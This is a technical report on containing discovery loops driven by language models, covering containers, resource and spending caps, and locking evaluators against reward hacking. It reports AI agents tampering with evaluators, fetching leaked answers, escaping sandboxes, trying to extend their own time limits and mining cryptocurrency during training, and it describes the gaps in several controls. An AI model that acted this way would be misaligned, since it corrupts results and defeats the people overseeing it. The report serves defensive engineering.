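# Containment and oversight of discovery loops driven by language models

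## What is a discovery loop, and what can go wrong in one?

A discovery loop is a repeated cycle in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model uses the high scorers as the basis for its next proposals. Researchers use these loops to search for faster algorithms, mathematical constructions, chip designs and, in some cases, better AI agents. The method suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. It can work even when most proposals fail, because running each program exposes the failures. The drawback is that the loop automatically runs code nobody has read, often thousands of times, and builds on whatever scores well.

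*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) traces the approach to two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved single functions and beat the best known results on the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve works on entire codebases and improved matrix multiplication algorithms that had stood for more than 50 years. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and university researchers released in 2024, generates research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts papers on the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that applies the method to itself, editing its own code and testing each new version on programming benchmarks.

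Running a discovery loop no longer requires a large laboratory. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a loop that a single operator ran on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model usage. Four of the loop's results went beyond the published state of the art in quantum information.

### One turn of the loop

Circle packing is a standard benchmark for discovery loops. The task is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635. A loop starts from a seed program that produces a mediocre arrangement, then repeats five stages that Ishibashi and colleagues describe.

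1. Choose a parent. The software picks one or more programs from the archive, which is the store of past candidates, their scores and their parents. A higher score raises a program's odds.
2. Build the prompt. This joins the parent's source code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. Get a candidate. The model returns a change to the parent's code, and the changed program is the candidate. (In other loops a candidate can be an agent or a bare solution.) The model or agent that writes candidates is the proposer.
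4. Run and score it. This is the job of the evaluator: the code, and any data it uses, that runs a candidate and gives it a score. For circle packing it has to check that the 26 circles fit without overlapping and then add up the radii.
5. Store it. The program and its score go into the archive, where a later turn can pick them as a parent.

A typical loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times. A candidate's lineage is the chain of changes that leads to it from the seed. The harness is everything around the model that makes the cycle run: prompts, tools, storage, scheduling, and scoring.

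Many harnesses also split the archive into "islands", separate pools that each run the cycle independently and occasionally exchange their top scorers. This is meant to keep the candidates varied, because in a single pool an early high scorer tends to become the ancestor of all the candidates before the search has tried much else.

In the older design, stage 3 is a single call to the model, which sees only the prompt and returns only text. Newer harnesses use a coding agent for this stage. In Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, the agent reads the repository, runs the evaluation, looks at the errors and fixes them before it submits a candidate. Proposers in the Infinity Machine get a shell and up to an hour each, so a problem receives from a handful to about fifteen proposals. The extra work on each candidate seems to improve results, since Ishibashi and colleagues got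 higher circle-packing scores from fewer, more carefully made candidates under the same token budget.

A model that only returns text can cheat only through the candidate program it writes, but an agent with a shell can also read and change files and start processes before that program is scored. The agent and the program therefore both need a sandbox, which is an isolated place to run code, usually a container, with limited access to files, the network and computing resources.

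### Loops that evolve solutions and loops that evolve agents

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve a solution. The programs improve while the proposer stays the same, and the user keeps the best program when the search ends. The AI Scientist roughly fits this description too, since its ideas and experiments change but the system producing them does not.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidate is a coding agent. Each turn, the parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a feature it lacks, and writes that feature into its own code. The child then takes the benchmark. It enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, because otherwise it could not produce children. Over 80 turns, the agents' score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% as their tools and workflow changed while the underlying language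 model stayed the same.

In an agent loop, the agent that the evaluator scores on one turn may write the candidates on the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a better score on coding benchmarks means a better ability to self-modify. A false score in a solution loop gives a bad answer and a bad starting point. In an agent loop, it also lets an agent write its successors without having shown that it can do so well.

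Some systems do both. The Infinity Machine has one loop for solutions and another that edits its own prompts, tools and skills.

### Four kinds of failure

An exploit is any way a candidate gains a score, access or resources that the designers did not mean to give it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of machine-learning systems surprising the people who built them. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. This distinction is a useful start but too coarse for choosing controls. Sorting exploits more finely, by what goes wrong, gives four kinds.

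- Runaway use of resources. A candidate or proposer eats processor time, memory, disk space or money without limit, as when a script in the AI Scientist kept launching new copies of itself. An ordinary bug is enough to cause this.
- Reaching outside the sandbox. In July 2026, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports, OpenAI agents working on an offline cybersecurity benchmark got out of their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face.
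- Evaluator tampering or leakage. Tampering means changing the code that computes or reports the score, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a check depended on. Leakage means that a candidate or proposer gets at test data or answers it was not meant to see.
- Loopholes in an untouched evaluator. A loophole is a flaw in unmodified scoring code that lets a wrong candidate score well. Ganesan's proposers gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration.

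Tampering and exploiting loopholes are both forms of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. An incident can fall under more than one heading. For example, an agent that leaves its sandbox to fetch the test answers has both reached outside and caused leakage.

Distinguishing these kinds of failure matters because a control that works on one can be useless against another. Containers and resource limits guard against runaway processes and escapes. Builders guard against tampering by putting the evaluator where the proposer cannot write to it. Neither measure stops a candidate from exploiting a loophole, because such a candidate stays inside its container, leaves the evaluator unchanged, and receives the score that the evaluator's code assigns.

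Builders try to guard against loopholes with a hidden test, whose inputs and results the proposer never sees, or a code-reading monitor, a second model that reads a candidate's code and judges whether it cheats. An archive of every version lets people trace an exploit back to the turn where it began. An approval gate stops the loop until a person or a fixed rule allows it to continue.

### Why one false score spreads

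A model that cheats on a single task produces one wrong result, but in a loop the false score also enters the archive that guides the rest of the search. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one inflated score can dominate parent selection and fill the population with descendants of the cheating solution, making further search nearly meaningless.

How fast this happens depends on the selection rule. The Infinity Machine gives each archived candidate the weight

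σ(10(s − m)) / (1 + c)

where s is the candidate's score, m is the mean of the top three scores in the archive, and c is the number of children the candidate already has. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A candidate's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Ganesan credits the rule in part to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Zhang and colleagues describe theirs in similar terms: selection is roughly proportional to an agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of its working children. The idea is to favour good parents that the search has not used much yet.

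Suppose the archive holds three honest candidates with scores of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 and no children. The mean m is 0.62, the weights are about 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and the candidates' shares of the turns are about 30, 33 and 37%, so selection only mildly favors higher scores.

Now a fourth candidate cheats and scores 1.00, which gives it a weight of 0.92. Its score also raises the mean, m, to about 0.75. Every honest candidate is now well below the mean, and the weight of the best one falls from 0.55 to 0.24. The cheating candidate is selected about 59% of the time.

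The divisor 1 + c limits the cheat's share only weakly. After one child, the cheat's weight halves, and if that child doesn't enter the archive, the cheat's share drops to about 42%. But a child starts from its parent's code, so it is likely to inherit the exploit. If the child also scores 1.00, m rises to 0.88 and the two have a combined share of about 85%.

| Candidate | Honest archive | After one false 1.00 | After its child also scores 1.00 |
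| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, 0.60 | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Honest, 0.62 | 33% | 13% | 5% |
| Honest, 0.64 | 37% | 16% | 6% |
| False 1.00 | – | 59% | 28% |
| Its child, also false | – | – | 56% |

The formula cannot distinguish a false 1.00 from a real breakthrough, which should be selected this often. A false 0.70 in the same archive would receive about 33% of selections, still the largest single share, and a person skimming the scores would be less likely to notice it. The Infinity Machine maps its scores onto a scale from 0 to 1, which limits how much a false score can skew selection. On an open-ended scale, a false score of 3 would receive 99.9% of selections under the same rule.

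Two other features of these harnesses help a candidate with a false score spread or become the final answer. Islands, which are meant to keep the search varied, exchange their top scorers, so a successful cheat can spread from one island to others. At the end of a session, the system usually returns the best-scoring candidate as its answer. The Infinity Machine returns the candidate with the best public score, though the score Ganesan reports for it comes from a separate private check.

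The timing of detection therefore matters. Catching an exploit before the candidate enters the archive limits the loss to one turn. If nobody notices it until fifty turns later, most of the run may be lost, and someone has to work out which of the candidate's descendants are still usable.

### Grading the evidence

Many papers list the controls in place, but far fewer record what a control did when something went wrong. The recorded cases fall into four grades. In the first, the control blocked a real attempt, meaning the exploit gained nothing. In the second, the control flagged the attempt during the run, early enough for a person or a rule to reject the candidate. In the third, the exploit worked, and the control only allowed people to find it afterwards, typically from logs or the archive. In the fourth, the control missed the exploit.

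Misses are the hardest of these to count, because a miss is reported only when something else reveals it. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

We can't judge how well a control works until something has tested it. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This is reassuring about the agents, but it doesn't show whether the sandboxes would have contained an agent that did misbehave.

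The strength of a test also depends on who came up with the exploit. In a scripted attack, researchers write an exploit and run it against the control. This is a fair way to check that the control works, and everyone knows the right outcome in advance. But it covers only the exploits the researchers thought of, so it is weaker evidence than an unprompted attempt, where a model finds its own way to cheat while trying to raise its score. Unprompted attempts are not rare. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's cyber tests cheated without being prompted to.

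### How often models cheat

The best current figures on reward hacking come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

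The individual numbers are rough. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore mean little, though a gap of sixty points is too large to be noise.

These rates are for agents on ordinary tasks, not for discovery loops. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared build cache, and deleting a large file that another team still needs counts as cheating. Such a task has no archive or selection, and the agent gets no second turn to build on a trick that worked.

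A loop gives a model many more chances to cheat than a single attempt does. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that a rate that looks small "still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". As a rough illustration, if a proposer cheated on 0.8% of turns, independently each time, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 turns, and would almost certainly do so in 1,000. The actual rate in a loop is unknown. It could be lower than 0.8% where the evaluator is hard to exploit, or much higher where the prompt pushes the model to beat a record.

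Even the ranking of models may not carry over. The seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's table are all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest models are also among the most capable. But Ishibashi and colleagues tested older OpenAI models in their loop and found that the more capable models hacked the evaluator more often.

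## What do isolated containers and resource limits stop?

A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Running a program in one limits what the program can reach and how many resources it can use, whether it is an exploit or just has a bug, but doesn't make a model less likely to cheat.

### What a container separates and what it shares

On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to files and hardware. It isolates a container by giving the programs inside it a restricted view of the machine.

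- Files. The container has its own file tree, which comes from a prepared image. A program inside can't open a file on the host machine unless the operator has mounted it, which means attaching that file or its folder to the container.
- Processes. A program inside can see and stop only the processes in its own container. The harness runs outside, so a candidate can't pause it or kill it.
- Network. The container has its own network connection, which the operator can filter or leave out altogether.
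- Credentials. Passwords and access keys on the host stay there unless the operator passes them in. An operator may well pass one in, because an agent has to call a model, and any code in the same container can then read that key.

Containers on one host share its kernel, processor, memory and disk. A flaw in the kernel can therefore break the isolation of all of them at once. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so it is more strongly isolated, but it takes longer to start and uses more memory. A more ordinary problem is that a container without resource limits can fill the host's memory or disk and crash the harness.

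By default, Docker, a popular container program, gives a new container outbound network access and doesn't limit its memory or number of processes. Saying that a loop "uses containers" therefore means little unless its builders also give the settings.

The checks also have to run at a level the model can't reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a shared computer. The language model is the untrusted user, and the software that runs it is the kernel, which decides which requests to carry out. All four personal-assistant agents examined in the paper checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so anything that takes over that code also takes over the check.

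Written rules are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues point out that the security guidance in an agent's instruction files depends on the model following it, so later text in the prompt can override it. A container with no network connection keeps a proposer offline even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt to stay offline.

### A tight configuration

The Infinity Machine is a good example of strict settings. Ganesan lists them:

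- Every proposer run and every scoring run gets a fresh container. A process that a proposer leaves running can't interfere with the scoring, and nothing carries over to the next turn by accident.
- The root file system, which holds the installed programs, is read-only. The proposer keeps its solution in a folder of its own.
- The network is off by default.
- The harness's code, the scorers, the hidden test data and all credentials stay outside.
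- If a task needs a large data set, the container gets it on a read-only volume.

With the network off and no key inside, calls to the language model have to come from outside the container. Usually, the harness holds the key and sends the prompt to the model, which returns a command, such as one to run a test script. The harness runs the command in the container and adds the output to the next prompt. Because every command and payment goes through the harness, it can also log the commands and add up the cost.

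Nobody has recorded this configuration blocking a real attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data. Ganesan saw no such attempts in the logs of 104 proposer runs on the first fourteen problems, but did not search the logs systematically, so some may have gone unnoticed.

### Limits on time, processes, memory and disk

Isolation does not stop a program inside its container from using too much of a resource. The operator needs to set a separate limit on each resource, and different parts of the system enforce these limits.

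| Resource | Enforcer | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | The harness, with its own clock | The harness kills the container |
| Number of processes | The host's kernel | The program can't start another process |
| Memory | The host's kernel | The kernel kills a process in the container |
| Disk | A quota or fixed-size volume on the host | Further writes fail |
| Model calls | The harness, or a proxy that forwards the calls | The next call doesn't go out |
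| Rented computing | The cloud provider | The provider stops the machines |

The process limit mainly defends against programs that start copies of themselves. If every copy starts one more and keeps running, the number doubles each round, and 20 rounds produce more than a million processes. With a limit of 256, growth stops after eight rounds and the machine stays usable.

The clock that limits running time has to be outside the container, where the candidate can't change it. When time runs out, the harness has to kill the whole container, because killing only the original program can leave the processes it started still running.

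Time limits can vary between experiments. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents run studies with human participants. Its coding agent manages its own time limit, so it can give slow jobs such as fitting a statistical model the time they need, but it can't exceed a fixed ceiling. The system also monitors how much storage the code uses and enforces a hard limit.

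Resource limits also stop legitimate work, which a loop can't easily distinguish from the work they are meant to stop. When a limit ends a good candidate's run, the archive records a failure or nothing, and the search moves elsewhere. Five of Ganesan's 104 runs ended without a valid solution, all because of limits. Four hit a spending limit at Modal, the cloud computing provider, while training small language models. The fifth reached the maximum number of steps.

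Ganesan loosened or repaired several limits after losses like these. The harness used to discard the work of a proposer that hit the step limit, but now it saves the latest state as it goes. A fixed 2 GB memory limit stopped the scoring of a valid quantum information solution, so the limit now depends on the task.

### Limits on spending

Spending needs its own limit, because a program that uses little memory and processor time can still run up a large bill for model calls. One of Ganesan's proposers ran for 40 minutes, used 2.1 million input tokens and cost $7.15. It pushed the total cost of a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. Ganesan then added a cap of $4 per run, which the harness checks before every model call.

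A cap of this kind is not exact. The harness knows what a run has spent so far, but it doesn't know what the next call will cost until the call is over. Suppose the most expensive single call costs c dollars. The harness allows a call only while the run's total is below $4, so the run must end below 4 + c. Fifteen runs then cost less than

15 × (4 + c) = 60 + 15c dollars.

The size of c depends mostly on prompt length. The $7.15 run cost about $3.40 per million input tokens, including the cost of the output. At that rate, a call with a 20,000-token prompt costs about 7 cents, and fifteen runs cost at most about $61. After an hour of work, an agent may send 200,000 tokens with every call, which raises the cost per call to about 68 cents and the maximum for fifteen runs to about $70.

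The formula assumes that a run makes one call at a time. If an agent can start five calls at once, all five may pass the check together, and the run can overshoot by the cost of five calls. A builder who needs an exact ceiling can have the harness reserve the most each call could cost before the call starts. The harness can calculate that amount from the length of the prompt and a cap it sets on the length of the reply, and refuse any call that might take the total past $4.

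The Infinity Machine's session budget is looser than its per-run cap because it only stops new proposers from starting. If two proposers start when a session has spent $9.99 of its $10, they can still add $8, plus whatever each spends beyond its $4 cap. The per-run cap was added after an overrun, most of which it would have prevented. The $7.15 run would have stopped at $4 plus the cost of at most one call, and the session would have ended at about $10.73 plus the cost of that call.

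A lower cap would save more money but could lose results. The most expensive of the runs that produced Ganesan's results cost $4.15, and a $3 cap would probably have cut it short. Five runs hit the $4 cap. Proposers have to keep their solution folder up to date because the harness can end a run at any call and scores whatever is in the folder.

### The AI Scientist incidents

The AI Scientist, a paper-writing system from 2024, is the best-known example of a loop that ran without most of these limits. The original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports in its passage on safe code execution that the implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describes the consequences.

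In one run, the system added code to its experiment file that launched the system's script again, and Python processes kept multiplying until a person stepped in. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model in training, at every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte. In some cases, experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. It also occasionally imported Python libraries unfamiliar to the researchers.

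Dharna and colleagues later collected an account from the researchers, which adds that the limit was two hours and that the system tried to raise it to four. This account differs slightly from the paper's, because the self-launching script crashes in it, while in the paper a person has to intervene. It also describes the runs as taking place in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description.

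Critics who went through the released code thought that many people had read too much into these events. Their main point was about the time limit. The edit that the researchers published was to the experiment file, which they had asked the model to edit. In an earlier version of the code, the time limit seems to have been in that file too. In the released version, it is in a separate harness file that the model apparently can't change. The released prompts contained no instruction to leave the time limit alone.

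The critics had a similar explanation for the script that relaunched itself. The prompt stated that "we will run" a certain command after each change and required, in capital letters, that the change use this command format. A model could easily conclude that its own code was supposed to run the command. The model's stated reason for the relaunch was that the next experiment would then start automatically. Saving a checkpoint at every step was wasteful, but nothing suggests that the system was trying to acquire storage. The critics also objected to any talk of escape, since there had been no sandbox.

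On the available evidence, the critics are probably right about all of this. The incidents don't show a model breaking out of a sandbox or rewriting the harness that controls it, so Dharna and colleagues' heading, "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", is an overstatement.

The objection doesn't remove the engineering problem, which exists whatever the model was trying to do. Processes multiplied until a person intervened, and nearly a terabyte of useless files accumulated on disk, because no automatic limit stopped either. A process limit would have contained the first incident, and a disk quota the second. A confused model can cause such failures as easily as a scheming one, and a model running in a loop for days has many chances to become confused.

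The time limit shows most clearly why the location of a control matters. If the limit is in a file that the proposer edits, the proposer can change it like any other part of the candidate. A harness with its own clock stops the experiment at the harness's limit, whatever number the experiment file contains, so the builder doesn't need to know whether the model understood the rule.

None of the three incidents shows an automatic control working. A person stopped the processes, the checkpoints filled the disk before the researchers found them, and the paper doesn't report whether editing a time limit let any experiment run longer.

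The paper recommends strict sandboxing with containers, storage limits, and restricted internet access, with an exception for Semantic Scholar, the search service the system uses to find related papers. It doesn't recommend a limit on processes, although the first incident showed the need for one. A later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), still describes the sandboxing as minimal, and strongly recommends that anyone running the system use containers, restrict internet access, and limit processes as well as storage.

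The lack of guardrails had one benefit. The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in one template, and the proposer fixed the error in every run that went on to produce a paper. Overly strict file permissions could have prevented the repair, so it makes sense to give the proposer a working folder where it can change files freely.

### How loops get packages, papers and models without an open network

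Cutting off the network is the simplest way to keep a candidate from fetching answers or contacting other people's systems. But many loops need something from outside, and the builder has to supply it without giving access to everything else.

When a container needs to download something, it is usually a software package. If the builder knows in advance which libraries the candidates will use, the builder can include them in the image so that the container doesn't have to download them. Otherwise the builder can run a local mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* checks each package and everything it depends on, and installs packages only in isolated virtual environments. A virtual environment keeps one project's packages from interfering with another's, but it is not a sandbox, because code running in it can still read the user's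 other files.

A system can limit access to scientific literature to certain stages. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, the network is on while one agent chooses a problem and another audits the task, because both have to check what has already been published, but it is off for the agent that independently checks the final result. Even with the network on, the agents depended on outside services. In one of Ganesan's runs, two literature services throttled the agents' requests, and the system went ahead with a task after confirming the existing record from a single web page.

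Another option is to let code in the container ask the host for specific services. *OpenAI4S* (2026) presents an open-source research agent that runs code in a persistent Python or R session, with operating-system sandboxing that the user can configure. The code reaches outside services by calling a Python interface to the host, which audits the calls. A program could, for example, request a database search without having its own network connection.

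An agent can reach a model through a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a proxy in the software that a team at Alibaba used to train an agent called ROME. It intercepts every model request from the agent's sandbox and sends it to the right model server. The team built it so that the agent would manage its prompts the same way in training and in use. The design also suits containment, because the sandbox needs a route only to the proxy, and the key for model access can stay with the proxy.

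The protection these arrangements give depends on what the service allows. A proxy that forwards requests to one model provider gives the agent very little outside access. A search service that returns any web page comes close to open access, though it logs the agent's requests. Anything the container can reach is also part of the boundary, so the operator has to patch and monitor it as carefully as the container itself.

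### Answers fetched from the web

The AI company Poolside found that it is hard to allow only some network access. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the score of one of the company's coding models, still in training, rose 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark related to SWE-bench. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The model didn't show the same jump on other benchmarks, so the team suspected reward hacking.

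The cause of the jump was inside the container. Each task came with a copy of the project's version history, which still included the later change that fixed the bug, and the model looked it up. The team closed that leak by removing the later history from the task images.

The team then read samples of the agents' work and found that the agents were also looking for solutions online. The tasks come from public projects, so the real fix is usually on the web, and the first place to look is GitHub, which hosts most of those projects. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the software that set up the agents and checked their answers needed it to install packages, and an agent can have a good reason to read the source code of a library it is using. The block did work well for the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, whose tasks come straight from public code.

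When GitHub was blocked, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries. Some of these attempts failed. But a builder might leave registries open so that candidates can install libraries, and a published package can contain the code that the agent is supposed to write.

Poolside decided not to block web access entirely, because many benchmark tasks need to download something and web search is one of the abilities the company wants to measure. Some cases were also hard to judge. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a graphics program and found a similar program on its author's website. The task's program was inspired by that one but did not copy it directly, and engineers normally look for related problems that someone has already solved.

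The team also added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, which reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Adams and colleagues still see some value in the sentence, because if an agent cheats after reading it, the cheating can't be blamed on an unclear task. They are also starting to log the agents' network requests, which makes it easier for a person to review what happened.

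In terms of the four grades, the GitHub block stopped some real attempts. Both leaks worked before the team discovered them. The team found the first because of an implausible score and the second by reading samples. A smaller jump in the score might not have prompted anyone to look.

The risk from letting a discovery loop look up answers online depends on its task. A loop that searches for a better circle packing can download the best known arrangement, but that only ties the record. The risk is much greater for a loop that evolves coding agents on a benchmark like SWE-bench, because the full answer to every task may be online, and an agent that is good at finding answers will outscore a better programming agent.

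### When the boundary fails

*Let It Flow* reports that the Alibaba team learned of a more serious problem when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by a wrong setting or an intruder.

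The violations recurred at irregular times in several runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training logs. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. None of the task prompts included instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

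The sandbox did not detect the activity, but a firewall outside it did. The firewall's alerts did not identify the program responsible, so the team needed detailed logs with accurate times to trace the alerts to the agent. The proxy for model requests did not help because it handled only those requests, and the code evidently had other ways to reach the network.

Several companies reported containment failures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the evaluation environment its models left in July had no direct internet access. Anthropic and Meta then reported that misconfigured test environments had given their models internet access (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*; Reuters, 2026, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*).

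None of these cases involved a discovery loop. ROME was in reinforcement-learning training, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, and the other three companies were testing their models' hacking skills. A model in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so the cases provide little evidence about how often a proposer working on circle packing would do the same. But they show that the actual settings may differ from what an operator believes they are.

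Anthropic's case also shows how hard it is to find such a failure afterwards. The company discovered its incidents by reviewing old transcripts (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to Tarre, the review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

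A short script inside the container can test the boundary before a run starts. It can try to open an outside connection, write to the root file system and start more processes than the limit allows, and the harness can block the run if any attempt succeeds. This would catch a network connection left open by mistake, but not an unknown flaw. For a more searching test, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as a company's employees, so that they can check whether its internal agents can bypass their restrictions.

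## Does putting the evaluator out of reach stop cheating?

A container protects the host machine, but not an evaluator that runs inside the container with the candidate. In many machine-learning tasks, the script that computes the score is an ordinary file in the same folder as the code the proposer must improve. Changing the line that prints the score is then easier than training a better model. Builders can prevent such tampering in several ways.

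### Five ways to lock an evaluator

The most thorough method is to compute the score in a separate process, using a clean copy of the evaluator. In circle packing, for example, the candidate runs in its container and writes out its arrangement as 78 numbers, three for each of the 26 circles. The harness copies out only those numbers and scores them with its own evaluator. The candidate can't change the result by printing its own score or editing a copy of the evaluator in the container. A separate process is needed because code that runs in the same process as the evaluator shares its memory, and may be able to change what the evaluator does without changing any file.

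Comparing file hashes takes less work. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character changes it. The harness records the evaluator's hash before a turn and calculates it again afterwards. A mismatch shows that the file has changed but not why, so the harness still needs a rule for what to do next.

Neither method prevents leakage, because an agent can copy the test answers without changing the evaluator. To stop that, the harness has to block reads of the test files while the proposer and the candidate are running, or leave the files out of the container.

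Some builders want the proposer to be free to edit everything. Just before the candidate runs, their harness can restore its own values for the settings that the score depends on, such as which data the test uses.

When fixed and editable code share a file, the builder can also limit which lines the proposer may change. Comments usually mark the start and end of the editable block, and the software that applies edits should reject any outside it. Anything a check relies on has to stay outside the block, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent could delete the markers that a check looked for.

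| Method | Exploit it addresses | What it doesn't cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring from a clean copy in a separate process | Evaluator tampering | Leakage |
| Comparing file hashes | Evaluator tampering, which it detects but doesn't undo | Changes that leave the files alone, and leakage |
| Denying reads of test files | Leakage | Evaluator tampering |
| Overwriting parameters at run time | Tampering with the settings the harness restores | Every other setting |
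| Limiting which lines may change | Tampering with fixed code in the same file | Leakage |

### Testing the locks separately and together

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested harnesses with neither, one or both of these protections. They used three ordinary machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables of customer data, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

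Each episode starts with a fresh workspace with the data, a training script, an evaluation script, and a reference version of the metric. An agent proposes changes to any of the files. The harness applies them, trains the model, runs the evaluation, and logs which files the code reads. It then looks for evidence of cheating: a changed hash on the evaluator, reads of test files during training, and a gap between the score the workspace reports and a trusted score.

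The experiment had four regimes. In the first, the open regime, the agent could edit the evaluator, and training code could read the test data. In the second, the harness locked the evaluator by taking the score from clean code outside the workspace. It also recorded changes to the evaluator's hash, but only the clean code protected the score. In the third, the agent could still edit the evaluator, but any attempt to read the test files during training failed. The fourth combined both protections.

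The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion). For each model and regime, Atinafu and Cohen ran 120 episodes with a scripted attacker that tried both tampering and leakage, 120 with a control that changed nothing, and 240 with ordinary agents whose prompt asked them only to improve the metric. The total was 3,840 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes in which each exploit succeeded. These shares were the same for both models.

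| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Unprompted tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing locked | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test files unreadable during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks show that the two protections block different routes. With only one of them on, the attacker still succeeded in every episode by using the other route. The 100% figures show that the route was open, but a script that works once will normally work every time, so 120 repetitions of one script provide little evidence about other attacks.

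The unprompted results are better evidence. The agents changed the evaluator in half of the episodes, and in the regimes without an evaluator lock, the reported scores rose well above the trusted ones. When the evaluator was locked, the changes gained nothing. If the agents attempted them at the same rate in the locked regimes, as the paper implies, the lock blocked about 480 attempts. Few other controls have a comparable record of blocking exploits.

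The ordinary agents never read the test files during training, so only the script tested that protection. It is also the weaker of the two protections, because the check runs inside the process it monitors, and Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that it can miss some reads. They suggest having the operating system enforce the rule instead.

The control episodes produced no false accusations. In the open regime, though, the reported and trusted scores differed in 11 of 240 episodes in which the agent had changed nothing. The detectors labelled these cases inconclusive because they found no changed hash or forbidden read. A harness that treated every score difference as cheating would have wrongly rejected almost 5% of the 240 honest episodes.

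Locking the evaluator raised the median run time by 25 to 31% for the ordinary agents. In a loop with a fixed amount of time, that would leave room for roughly 760 to 800 turns instead of 1,000. The lock itself accounts for only a small part of this increase, because both protections together added only about 2% when the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger. A rewritten evaluator can also skip the real test, which may have shortened runs in the open regime and so widened the gap.

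### How far the 50% figure carries

The 50% rate probably reflects the agents' design more than how often models cheat. Atinafu and Cohen pooled results from two designs of ordinary agent, each of which ran half of the episodes. If one design always rewrote the evaluator and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 50% for any model. Two models that differ more than sixfold in size both had a rate of 50%.

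Chance is a less convincing explanation. If each episode independently had a 50% chance of tampering, a batch of 240 would contain exactly 120 cases only about 5% of the time. But the abstract gives the rate as approximately 50%, so the counts may not be exactly 120, and the paper doesn't report the two designs separately. The more convincing explanation is therefore still an inference.

The definition of an attempt is also broad, because it counts any proposed change to the evaluation script, whatever the reason. A model as weak as TinyLlama may rewrite a file simply because it is available, and break the scoring as a result.

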